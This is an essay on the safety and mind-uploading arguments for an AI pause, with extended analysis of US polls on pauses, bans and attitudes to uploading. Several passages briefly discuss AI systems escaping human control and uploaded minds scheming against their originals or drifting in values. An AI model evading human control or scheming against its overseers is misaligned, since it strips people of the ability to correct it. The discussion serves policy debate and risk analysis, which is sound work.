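# Safety and Mind Uploading as Public Reasons for an AI Pause

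## What are the safety rationale and the upload rationale for pausing AI?

An AI pause is a temporary or indefinite halt to developing AI systems more powerful than today's. The usual argument for a pause, the safety rationale, is that advanced AI systems are dangerous and nobody can yet reliably control them. A less familiar argument, the upload rationale, is that a pause would give researchers time to copy human minds into computers before superintelligence exists, so that the uploaded people can work on making it safe.

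Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. The Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) defines it more strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans on every cognitive task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and many writers treat it as the last stage before superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is hard partly because engineers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its aims into it as rules. A high score does not show what the system will do in situations its training never covered.

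Mind uploading, which researchers also call whole brain emulation, means copying a person's brain in enough detail that a computer can run it as a working mind. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes doing this either by scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer or by gradually replacing the brain's parts. Unlike a chatbot, which reproduces some human behaviour using quite different machinery, an emulation has to reproduce the brain's machinery. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) lists three capabilities needed to build one: recording brain activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring, and modelling both digitally.

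In May 2026, the Allen Institute estimated in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that human brain emulation is a few decades away, and that fruit fly and larval zebrafish emulations are three to eight years away. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

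Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Transhumanists have long been interested in uploading. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy*, considered what would happen if uploads arrived before human-level AI. But transhumanists disagree about restraining AI, so you can't infer from a person's enthusiasm for uploading whether they want a pause. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports on an online panel that January at which the philosopher Max More stressed the risk of not using AGI, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might help. By contrast, the sociologist James Hughes, also a transhumanist, finds a strong case against creating alien machine minds in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), but only a weak one against the gradual, democratic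 enhancement of human beings.

### The safety rationale

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003, sets out the safety rationale in a strategy update from January 2024. MIRI (2024) takes a very pessimistic view, but the skeleton of the argument is common to many people who want a pause:

1. Unless someone stops them, AI developers will build systems smarter than humans, perhaps soon. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean 14.6.
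2. Nobody knows how to align such systems, and progress has been small compared with what the problem requires.
3. People would probably lose control of a superintelligence that nobody had aligned, and the result could be human extinction. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reports this as the central claim of that year's book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president: loss of control is the default outcome, not an unlucky one.
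4. Alignment research will not catch up in time while the race continues.

Yudkowsky and MIRI conclude that governments should stop the race. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, backed by an international agreement with real enforcement. Failing that, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Until recently, MIRI had more hope in a technical fix than in a treaty, because the difficulties of a treaty are so obvious. It changed its mind as it grew less hopeful about a timely technical solution and as the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than it had expected.

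A person can accept this reasoning without being as pessimistic as MIRI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, and thinks that is far too high for an irreversible outcome, would support much the same policy.

The weak spot in the safety rationale is how the pause ends. MIRI's exit condition, meaning what must be true before the pause ends, has two parts. Humanity's understanding of these systems must have changed drastically, and developers must be able to keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. MIRI concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to go ahead, but it would also consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Uploads enter the argument here, at the question of when to end the pause.

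### The upload rationale

In a footnote to its call for a halt, MIRI relays Soares's proposal that researchers pursue human brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead of trying to build AGI from scratch. Soares argues that this route is far less risky and has much clearer criteria for success, so regulators would not have to make the hard judgement of when AI has become safe. He adds that it could still deliver many of the near-term benefits of aligned AGI. In another footnote, MIRI reports that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, but should first enhance human minds, "e.g., via uploading", and then let the smarter people work alignment out. MIRI presents this as the two men's view and notes that its staff differ in how hopeful they are.

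MIRI does not, in either footnote, ask governments to pause AI for the sake of uploads. The full upload rationale is a reconstruction that combines the two footnotes with a claim about timing, and some of its parts are stronger than others.

The upload rationale begins from the claim that alignment is solvable, but not by people as they are now. The fullest recent defence is *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of having a solution from actually having one. Most sciences can recover from this mistake because a wrong theory rarely kills everyone. They argue that giving the job to an AI system does not help, since a system able to solve the problem would be clever enough to be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. One reader who commented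 under MIRI's update disagreed, guessing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader added that physicists also looked stuck during the decades they spent looking for the ether. If that is right, the field needs more people with different ideas, and a pause could supply those without any uploads.

The next claim is that uploads could do what ordinary researchers cannot. A faithful copy of a person is only as clever as that person, and *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue on using uploads for alignment research, says the advantage would be speed: "simply" run the researchers faster. But Yudkowsky and Soares want people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, and extra hours would not obviously make a good researcher that capable. Somebody would have to modify the uploads as well.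 Early emulations would also need a lot of hardware even without a speedup. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 top-end, H100-class AI chips. A treaty that capped the size of computing clusters would need an exemption for emulations.

Most of the appeal of uploading comes from a claim about values. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* turns this into an existence proof: a scanned copy of a person, run faster, would be a more capable mind whose aims nearly match those of a less capable one. The author allows that a copy might still scheme against its original if, for instance,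 the original forced it to work constantly.

I would expect trouble sooner than that.

Scientists understand the brain's learning rules, by which connections strengthen and fade over hours and days, less well than any other part of emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a copy with slightly wrong rules would probably drift from the original much as a person changes under long-term drug use, remaining recognisable but with altered learning, emotions and personality. Hanson warned in 1994 of a different danger, that uploads who value copying themselves would come to outnumber the rest, because uploads are quick and cheap to copy.

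*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also directly disputes Soares's point about lower risk. It argues that nobody can build a whole brain without first building partial ones, which would give AI researchers dangerous capabilities. The Allen Institute somewhat supports this worry by listing more accurate and efficient AI among the benefits of emulation research. The 2026 memo estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation before AGI would speed AI up by only about a day, but this is limited reassurance because Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars. The objection would be much weaker if the pause held and governments could stop companies from turning brain research into stronger AI.

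Uploading might offer clearer criteria, since regulators could in principle ask whether an upload remembers, reasons and behaves as the original person did. That question is easier to answer than whether an untested superintelligence will stay friendly, but it is still not easy. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from the data of many brains, so there would be no original to compare them with. An emulation that behaves plausibly for a few minutes also may not do so for a year.

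The last claim, that uploads will come too late without a pause, is the best supported part of the argument. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before human emulation would arrive at current funding. It estimates that even with superintelligent help, a first human emulation would take at least six months and more realistically over a year, because researchers must still slice, stain and image physical tissue. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that enhancement in general cannot run alongside AI development, since the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment. On Schons's optimistic date, a pause that began now would have to last more than twenty years for the first upload to exist, and longer for uploads to solve anything.

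Few recent statements mention uploads. The book's supplement recommends enhancement as one of several options worth funding, but it discusses biotechnology, not uploading. Yudkowsky did discuss uploads at the January 2026 panel, if Stellar Moments' unsigned summary, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), is accurate. It describes him as open to a plan in which a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads modify one of the group, watch what changes, and work their way up until they can solve alignment. Mindplex's account of the same panel omits the plan and describes him as sceptical about augmenting brains by merging with AI or using it to enhance cognition. The two accounts could both be true, since copying a human brain differs from joining one to an AI system, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence of his considered position.

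### Three ways uploads can enter the case for a pause

A campaigner who believes all this still has to decide what to tell people. The messages below are illustrations, not quotations from any campaign.

Advocates can give uploads as the only reason for a pause, as in "Pause AI so that human minds can be copied into computers before superintelligence exists." This message gives listeners who find uploading absurd or repellent no reason to agree. It is also incomplete as an argument because it leaves out why uploads need to come first. The obvious explanation is that superintelligence would be dangerous without them, which is the safety rationale. Only someone who wants uploads first for another reason, such as living longer, could accept the argument without the safety rationale.

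Advocates can present mind uploading as a second reason for a pause, alongside safety: "Pause AI because nobody can control superintelligence, and because the time gained would let us develop mind uploading." A listener can reject the uploading reason and still support the pause. Whether people judge the two reasons separately or let dislike of one turn them against the other is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the public feels about uploading.

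Uploads can also be the condition for ending a pause that people defend on safety grounds: "Pause AI because nobody can control superintelligence, and lift the pause once uploaded researchers have worked out how to make it safe." This is compatible with the safety rationale, because the danger is still the reason for the pause and uploads are a proposal for how to end it. It is also closest to what Soares and Yudkowsky have written, though they do not insist on it. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they offer to "shake hands" on a shutdown with people who reject human enhancement, and to leave that argument until the immediate danger has passed.

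The wording of such an exit condition matters. If the pause ends when the first upload exists, companies could resume work with alignment still unsolved, when the safety rationale would be as strong as it was at the start. If it ends when uploads have solved alignment, somebody must check their solution, which is the difficulty that Soares's proposal was meant to spare regulators.

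## How much public support does a pause have when the reason given is safety?

About two-thirds of Americans support an AI pause when a pollster calls it temporary and says it will last until AI is safe or better regulated. Support is far lower when respondents can choose safety rules instead. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked voters to choose between banning more powerful AI for now and making companies follow safety rules, and only 21% chose the ban.

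### Polls on the pace of AI

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. The result dates from the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, and no later poll on slowing or stopping AI seems to have appeared by early December. Opposing superintelligence is not quite the same as supporting a pause, since a voter could oppose it and still want modest improvements to chatbots over the next year.

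Other polls ask only about speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too quickly in the country and 8% think too slowly. Another 27% think the pace is about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults for this poll between 24 and 28 September. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling instead of letting people sign up, so this is one of the more trustworthy samples on the subject.

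Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has almost the same figure, 63%, for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll of 9 to 11 May. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed, so the similar Pew and AP-NORC figures are weak evidence that opinion barely moved between February and September.

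Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a YouGov poll from the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In September, an AP-NORC poll put those figures at 76% and 54%. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, which might have swayed some Republicans, but the wider gap could also come from the change of pollster.

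CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That worry is close to the fear behind the safety rationale, so some people evidently share the fear without wanting the halt MIRI wants.

Some of the public's worry about AI is that people will misuse it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, notes that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A pause would limit misuse of future systems but leave today's systems in use, and rules on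 who may use them might help more.

Few voters treat AI as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly, while a quarter thought it likely but didn't. "Don't care" is harsh, because someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably rank that first. Still, a politician who ignored AI in June would have lost few votes over it.

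### Polls on a pause

The most recent poll on an actual pause concerns a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His co-sponsor is Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas.

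*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would keep the pause until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models, while the ban has no exit condition. Companies that broke either one would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence elsewhere.

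The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. Its definition covers any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes most of what people call AGI. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not mention mind uploading. But if a court counted an emulation as an AI system, the ban could cover a faithful copy of an ordinary person, because the copy would be designed to match human performance.

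In mid-September, the proposal's sponsors had announced it but had not yet introduced it in Congress. Other politicians have been wary of Sanders's idea. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that possible Democratic presidential candidates avoided questions about his proposed pause in August.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill and found that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Majorities of Democrats (72%), independents and third-party voters (70%) and Republicans (63%) supported it. The firm published the results on 9 September, a day after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. His resignation probably came too late to affect many of the answers.

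The 68% figure covers two policies at once. A voter who wanted a pause but thought a permanent ban went too far had to accept both or reject both. The figure therefore can't show how much support either policy would get alone.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked about a pause separately, in a survey of 2,000 US adults that the consultancy Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. FLI is an advocacy group that published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on the most powerful AI systems, so it has a stake in the result.

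The same survey has a second 64% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. It is the share of adults who said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This includes the 30% of adults who chose "never".

Before answering, people read descriptions of what advanced AI might do, reproduced in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The passage on superhuman AI fairly mentions both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but people also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Someone who had never considered this might well become more cautious before answering.

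People then rated each policy separately, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Since 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything that sounded careful. In the second case, the 64% overstates how many people specifically want a halt.

The survey also asked which considerations were good reasons for or against building superhuman AI. Of the adults surveyed, 66% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to build it. As good reasons to build it, 58% accepted ending disease, ageing and death, and 53% accepted expanding human capabilities and consciousness, the lowest share for any of the six benefits listed. Transhumanist aims therefore have some public appeal, but Bryson Gillette presented them as reasons to go ahead with AI, whereas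 the upload rationale uses them as a reason to wait.

An earlier poll suggests that FLI's sponsorship did not create the majority for a pause. The survey company Verasight funded its own poll of 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour, 16% against and 17% not sure. Just over half of the supporters were strongly in favour.

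Verasight still worded its question in a way that favored the pause. It began by telling respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and did not mention any experts who disagreed. The pause would apply to AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" and last "until stronger regulations are in place". Respondents could easily imagine that they would lose nothing they already used.

### A ban that wins by 46 points and loses by 45

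The AI Policy Institute's poll shows most clearly how much the alternative matters. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. It weighted the sample to resemble the electorate and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

Three of the questions were forced choices, meaning that respondents had to pick one of two stated policies or say they were not sure. Across the three questions, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists these policies:

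- **No regulation:** users are responsible for anything illegal they do with AI, and the companies that make it face no additional rules.
- **Guardrails:** companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- **Ban:** building AI more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until further research proves that such systems would be safe.

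| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% to 66% | 26% to 64% | 18% to 69% | 19% to 66% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |

These results are consistent, because a voter who ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last will choose the ban in the first row and reject it in the second. This kind of voter is common. If 63% prefer a ban to no regulation and only 21% prefer it to guardrails, at least 42% of voters back the ban in the first row but not in the second. At most a third of the ban's supporters in the first row also choose it over guardrails.

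AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as mostly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". Its questions about local data centres support this reading. Voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. This 19-point drop is smaller than the 42-point drop for the ban on more powerful AI, so voters seem more attached to keeping data centres out of their area than to stopping AI progress.

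The 21% is the better estimate of how many people want a pause as their first choice, and the 63% shows how many would accept one if the alternative were nothing. If Congress can't agree on safety rules, a pause bill might attract about 63% support. Once lawmakers have a credible safety bill to consider, most of that support could go to it instead.

From MIRI's point of view, the guardrails option also had an unfair advantage. Under it, companies would have to stop AI from evading human control, which MIRI thinks nobody can yet do for a superintelligence. Voters who took the option at face value could expect both more powerful AI and safety, so they had little reason to choose a ban. More of them might choose one if they came to believe that such guardrails would fail, but the poll did not test this.

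The wording also made the ban easy to support. The institute writes that it paired each option with its strongest objection, but these three questions include no objections. They did not remind voters that a ban might delay new medicines or help China catch up. A separate question, about agreeing safety standards with other countries, did include a warning that China might carry on without restrictions. Support there was 55% to 26%, compared with 65% to 19% for a formal safety review at home. The two policies differ, so the warning may not explain the gap, but mentioning China would probably lower support for a ban.

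On a different question in the poll, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, and 8% disagreed. Read literally, this is a conditional ban on superintelligence, with four times the support that the ban got when guardrails were the alternative. The higher figure may partly reflect the question's format, since people tend to agree with a sensible-sounding statement when they see no alternative to it. Many may also have taken the proposal for a guardrail, because it would make companies meet a safety requirement before they build something.

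Support for rules is also high in other polls. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Both figures are well above the 67% who supported a pause in Verasight's poll a year earlier.

The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes the institute's mission partly as using public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Mandatory safety rules, the kind of policy the institute promotes, won every comparison in which they appeared. That result deserves some suspicion, though the institute publishes the full wording of its polls and reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar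 answers.

### The 2023 polls

The wording of polls on a pause has been disputed since the first ones. After FLI's open letter in 2023, YouGov asked Americans about pausing some kinds of AI development, using three versions of the question. Between 58% and 61% were in favour and 19% to 23% were against. Critics objected that YouGov had mentioned more than a thousand technology leaders who supported the pause but no opponents. Few people had a settled opinion at the time, so mentioning so many prominent supporters could have suggested an expert consensus.

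Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a more neutral question that April. It told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly explained why other leaders disagreed. It recruited 2,444 adults through the survey platform Prolific and adjusted the results to match the US population. In the adjusted results, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

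The criticism was reasonable, but it may not explain the difference. One of YouGov's three versions included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% in support and 21% opposed. The lower figure from Rethink Priorities could also reflect its different sample or a more persuasive summary of the opposing case. The gap is only seven to ten points. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a ban fell 42 points when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, so the policies a pollster offers matter much more than whether the question mentions critics.

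The Rethink Priorities survey also shows that many people wanted a pause for reasons other than extinction. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Even if everyone in that 22% supported the pause, another 29% of the population supported it without thinking extinction that likely. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to support a pause, as were those who worried about AI in daily life. The public seems to mean much more by "safety" than MIRI does, which probably helps the safety rationale because people with different worries can agree with it.

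### How the questions end the pause

Recent poll questions about a pause nearly always include an exit condition, and it nearly always concerns safety or regulation.

| Poll | What would stop | What would end the halt | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Advanced AI, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | A new federal agency sets rules; nothing ends the ban | 68% to 25% |
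| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI more powerful than today's | Research proves it safe | 63% to 17% against no regulation; 21% to 66% against guardrails |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI smarter than humans | Companies show that they can control it | 82% to 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Advanced AI | Proof that it is safe | 64% in favour |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | Stronger regulations | 67% to 16% |

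A pause is easier to support when it comes with an exit condition such as "until proven safe". The condition gives the reason for the pause and suggests that companies could end it by doing adequate safety work. Someone who likes AI can agree and expect the pause to last a year or two, while someone who thinks superintelligence can never be proven safe can agree and expect it to last forever. A survey question with this wording counts both as supporters of a pause, although they would disagree about ending it if a company claimed to have proof of safety.

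No published poll has varied only the condition for ending a pause, so we can only infer how using uploads as that condition would affect support. Describing the pause as lasting "until human minds can be copied into computers" would remove the safety reason people now hear for it, while "until uploaded researchers have proved AI safe" would keep that reason but also require people to believe in uploading.

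Either wording would also mean a pause of more than twenty years, even if Schons's optimistic date is right, and a pollster could hardly call that "temporary" without misleading people. The majorities of 63% to 68% supported a halt until AI is safe or regulated, so we can't assume the same support for a halt until uploads exist.

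## How do people react to mind uploading?

In a 2023 survey, 59% of Americans with an opinion on uploading human minds to computers opposed it. Opposition probably falls to about half of all adults when those with no opinion are included. In the same survey, 69% supported a six-month AI pause, but that percentage was calculated differently, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Both figures come from Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI systems, especially ones that might have feelings. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began in 2021, and the uploading questions come from a one-off supplement run from May to July 2023. The institute recruited 1,099 US adults through commercial survey panels and weighted their answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. No other national survey seems to have asked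 the same people about both a pause and uploading.

### What the AIMS survey asked

The supplement had two questions on uploading. In one, people read arguments for and against it and placed themselves on a scale between the two sides. The arguments in favour were that uploaded people could use fewer resources, live longer without biological disease, become more intelligent and have "a greater ability to improve the world". The arguments against were that people would be "no longer truly human", that uploading would change who we are and how we want to live, and that it would distract us from improving the real world. In the other question, people said whether they agreed with a statement supporting humans "using advanced technology in the future to upload their minds into computers".

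Neither question mentions superintelligence or alignment. The line about improving the world comes closest to the upload rationale, but few people would guess that it meant a small team of uploaded researchers working out how to control AI. Both questions also describe uploading as something humans in general might do. Someone who dislikes that idea might still accept a hundred volunteers doing it for a particular job, and the survey doesn't show how many people hold that view.

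To ask about an AI pause, the institute reused two versions of YouGov's 2023 question. One cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and the other cited critics who expected large benefits from AI research. Both versions described a six-month pause, but a pause for uploads would need to last twenty years or more.

The institute asked about AI risk and safety early on and left more speculative topics, such as science fiction, until later. By the time people reached the questions on uploading, they had probably already considered whether AI would cause human extinction.

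A comparison with the main AIMS survey suggests that the surrounding questions affect people's answers. In the supplement, 70% of people with an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI. In the main 2023 survey, which asked mostly about the moral treatment of AI, 62% supported banning artificial sentience. Different people answered the two surveys, so the surrounding questions may not explain the whole difference, but the supplement's questions about danger could well have made people more hostile to uploading too. In that respect the supplement is fairly realistic, because a pause campaigner would usually bring up uploads just after talking about danger.

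The supplement also classed uploads as a kind of AI for its respondents, defining "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans and listing "virtual copies of human brains" among the examples. Taken literally, the ban on sentience in robots or AI would therefore cover any upload able to feel pleasure or pain, though most people who supported it were probably picturing a robot. Still, the definition conflicts with a central idea of the upload rationale, that an uploaded person is a safer alternative to AI because the upload is human.

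### Who the percentages count

Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 71% support for a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans and 72% for a ban on robot-human hybrids. Both figures are slightly higher than the 69% for an AI pause, but when all respondents are counted, support for a pause is higher than support for either ban.

The institute leaves out people with no opinion when it reports agreement or disagreement with a statement, but it counts all respondents for the pause. *AI’s Moment is Here. Let’s Get it Right* (2023), a Humanist Perspectives article by Justin Bullock, one of the supplement's authors, has lower figures for every ban but the same figure for the pause. This would be expected if Bullock counted all respondents throughout.

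| Policy | Sentience Institute | Humanist Perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% | 69% |
| Global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72% | 64% |
| Global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71% | 62% |
| Global ban on sentience in robots or AI | 70% | 59% |
| Ban on general AI smarter than humans | 63% | 57% |
| Global ban on data centres able to train such AI | 64% | 56% |

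On this reading, between 10% and 16% of people had no opinion on each ban. If a similar share had no opinion on uploading, and the 59% figure excludes them, 50% to 53% of all adults opposed it. Uploading is less familiar than most of these topics, so the share without an opinion could be larger and the opposition smaller. "Most Americans oppose mind uploading" may therefore be slightly too strong, although opponents clearly outnumber supporters.

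Oddly, 71% of people with an opinion would ban AI-enhanced humans worldwide while only 59% oppose uploading, which changes a person far more than most enhancements would. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may partly explain this. In the supplement, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation to slow AI down, but 37% agreed with one opposing it. These add up to 108%, so the wording must have affected some people's answers. The same tendency would raise support for a ban when the statement begins "I support a global ban". If the 59% comes from the statement in favour of uploading, the tendency would also lower opposition to uploading, and the real difference between the two attitudes would be smaller than 12 points.

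The institute also left "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids" undefined. A hearing aid that uses AI to filter out noise arguably makes its owner an AI-enhanced human, but the 62% of Americans who supported banning AI-enhanced humans probably weren't thinking of hearing aids. Bullock guesses that people imagined someone whose abilities AI had dramatically improved, or a cyborg with machinery in place of much of the body. Sentience Institute suggests that uploads might count as enhanced humans or as hybrids, but nothing shows that respondents thought of them that way. Support for the bans is better evidence of a general dislike of merging people with machines than of views on uploading.

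The institute offers several explanations for this dislike. People may feel that machines threaten what is special about humans, they may prefer things to stay as they are, or they may be prejudiced against minds that don't run on biology. The institute also suggests that support for the bans could come from a general fear of advanced AI. Campaigners would need to know which explanation is right. They might ease a fear of AI by describing how an upload differs from a chatbot, but that wouldn't persuade someone who thinks an uploaded person is no longer human.

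There is some evidence that fear of AI plays a part. Sentience Institute combined support for bans on AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and hybrids into one measure of caution, and people who scored high on it also tended to see AI as a threat to human existence. This correlation suggests that people worried about extinction, the natural audience for the safety rationale, may be less open than average to uploads as a reason for a pause.

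The headline percentages don't show how many people both supported the pause and opposed uploading. If about half of adults opposed uploading and 69% supported the pause, then between about a fifth and a half did both. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have made the data from their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* public, so a researcher could calculate the actual share.

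The data are also more than three years old. In the 2023 supplement, 49% of people thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026. The pollsters used different questions and samples, but opinion on AI has probably shifted since 2023, and opinion on uploading may have shifted too.

### The scientist who uploads himself

The main experiments on why people dislike mind uploading come from a Finnish group. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies, each built around a short story, with 952 participants in total.

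In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that travel to his brain and replace its neurons one at a time, copying each neuron's function to a computer. When the machines have copied every neuron, they shut down, the scientist's body falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. The group based the story on a 1988 sketch by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The story is a version of the gradual replacement that Chalmers describes.

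Participants then rated nine or ten statements about the scientist, for example that he had acted irresponsibly or that what he did should be illegal. The researchers averaged the ratings into a single score for approval or disapproval. The score measures how participants morally judged one man who chose to upload himself, not whether they would support a research programme or a government policy.

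The group also measured the participants' personalities, values and tastes, and looked for the ones that went with approval. Its most consistent results concern three traits:

- **Science fiction:** how much a person reads, watches and enjoys it.
- **Purity:** how far a person's morality rests on ideas of decency and sanctity. One statement on the scale calls chastity an important virtue.
- **Sexual disgust:** how disgusted a person would be by, for instance, hearing two strangers have sex.

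The table shows the change in approval associated with a one-point rise in each trait, holding the other traits in the analysis constant. The researchers scored approval and the traits on seven-point scales. The first study measured disapproval, so its signs are reversed here.

| Participants | Science fiction | Purity | Sexual disgust | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans recruited online | +0.10 | −0.25 | not reported | 20% |
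| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.24 | −0.27 | not measured | 31% |
| 221 visitors to the same library | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 | 32% |
| 303 Finnish students | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 9% |

These effects are modest. Among students alike on the other two traits, someone at the top of the science fiction scale would approve about 1.3 points more than someone at the bottom. Together, the three traits explained about a tenth of the differences between students. The figures in the last column can't be fairly compared across groups, because some analyses included other traits, such as religiosity in the American study.

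The science fiction result could mean that familiarity makes uploading less alarming, which would help anyone trying to persuade people to accept it. But people who already like strange ideas may also be drawn to science fiction. Laakasuo and colleagues measured familiarity with science fiction and views on uploading at a single point in time, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. That would require an experiment that gives people stories about uploading and tests whether their views change.

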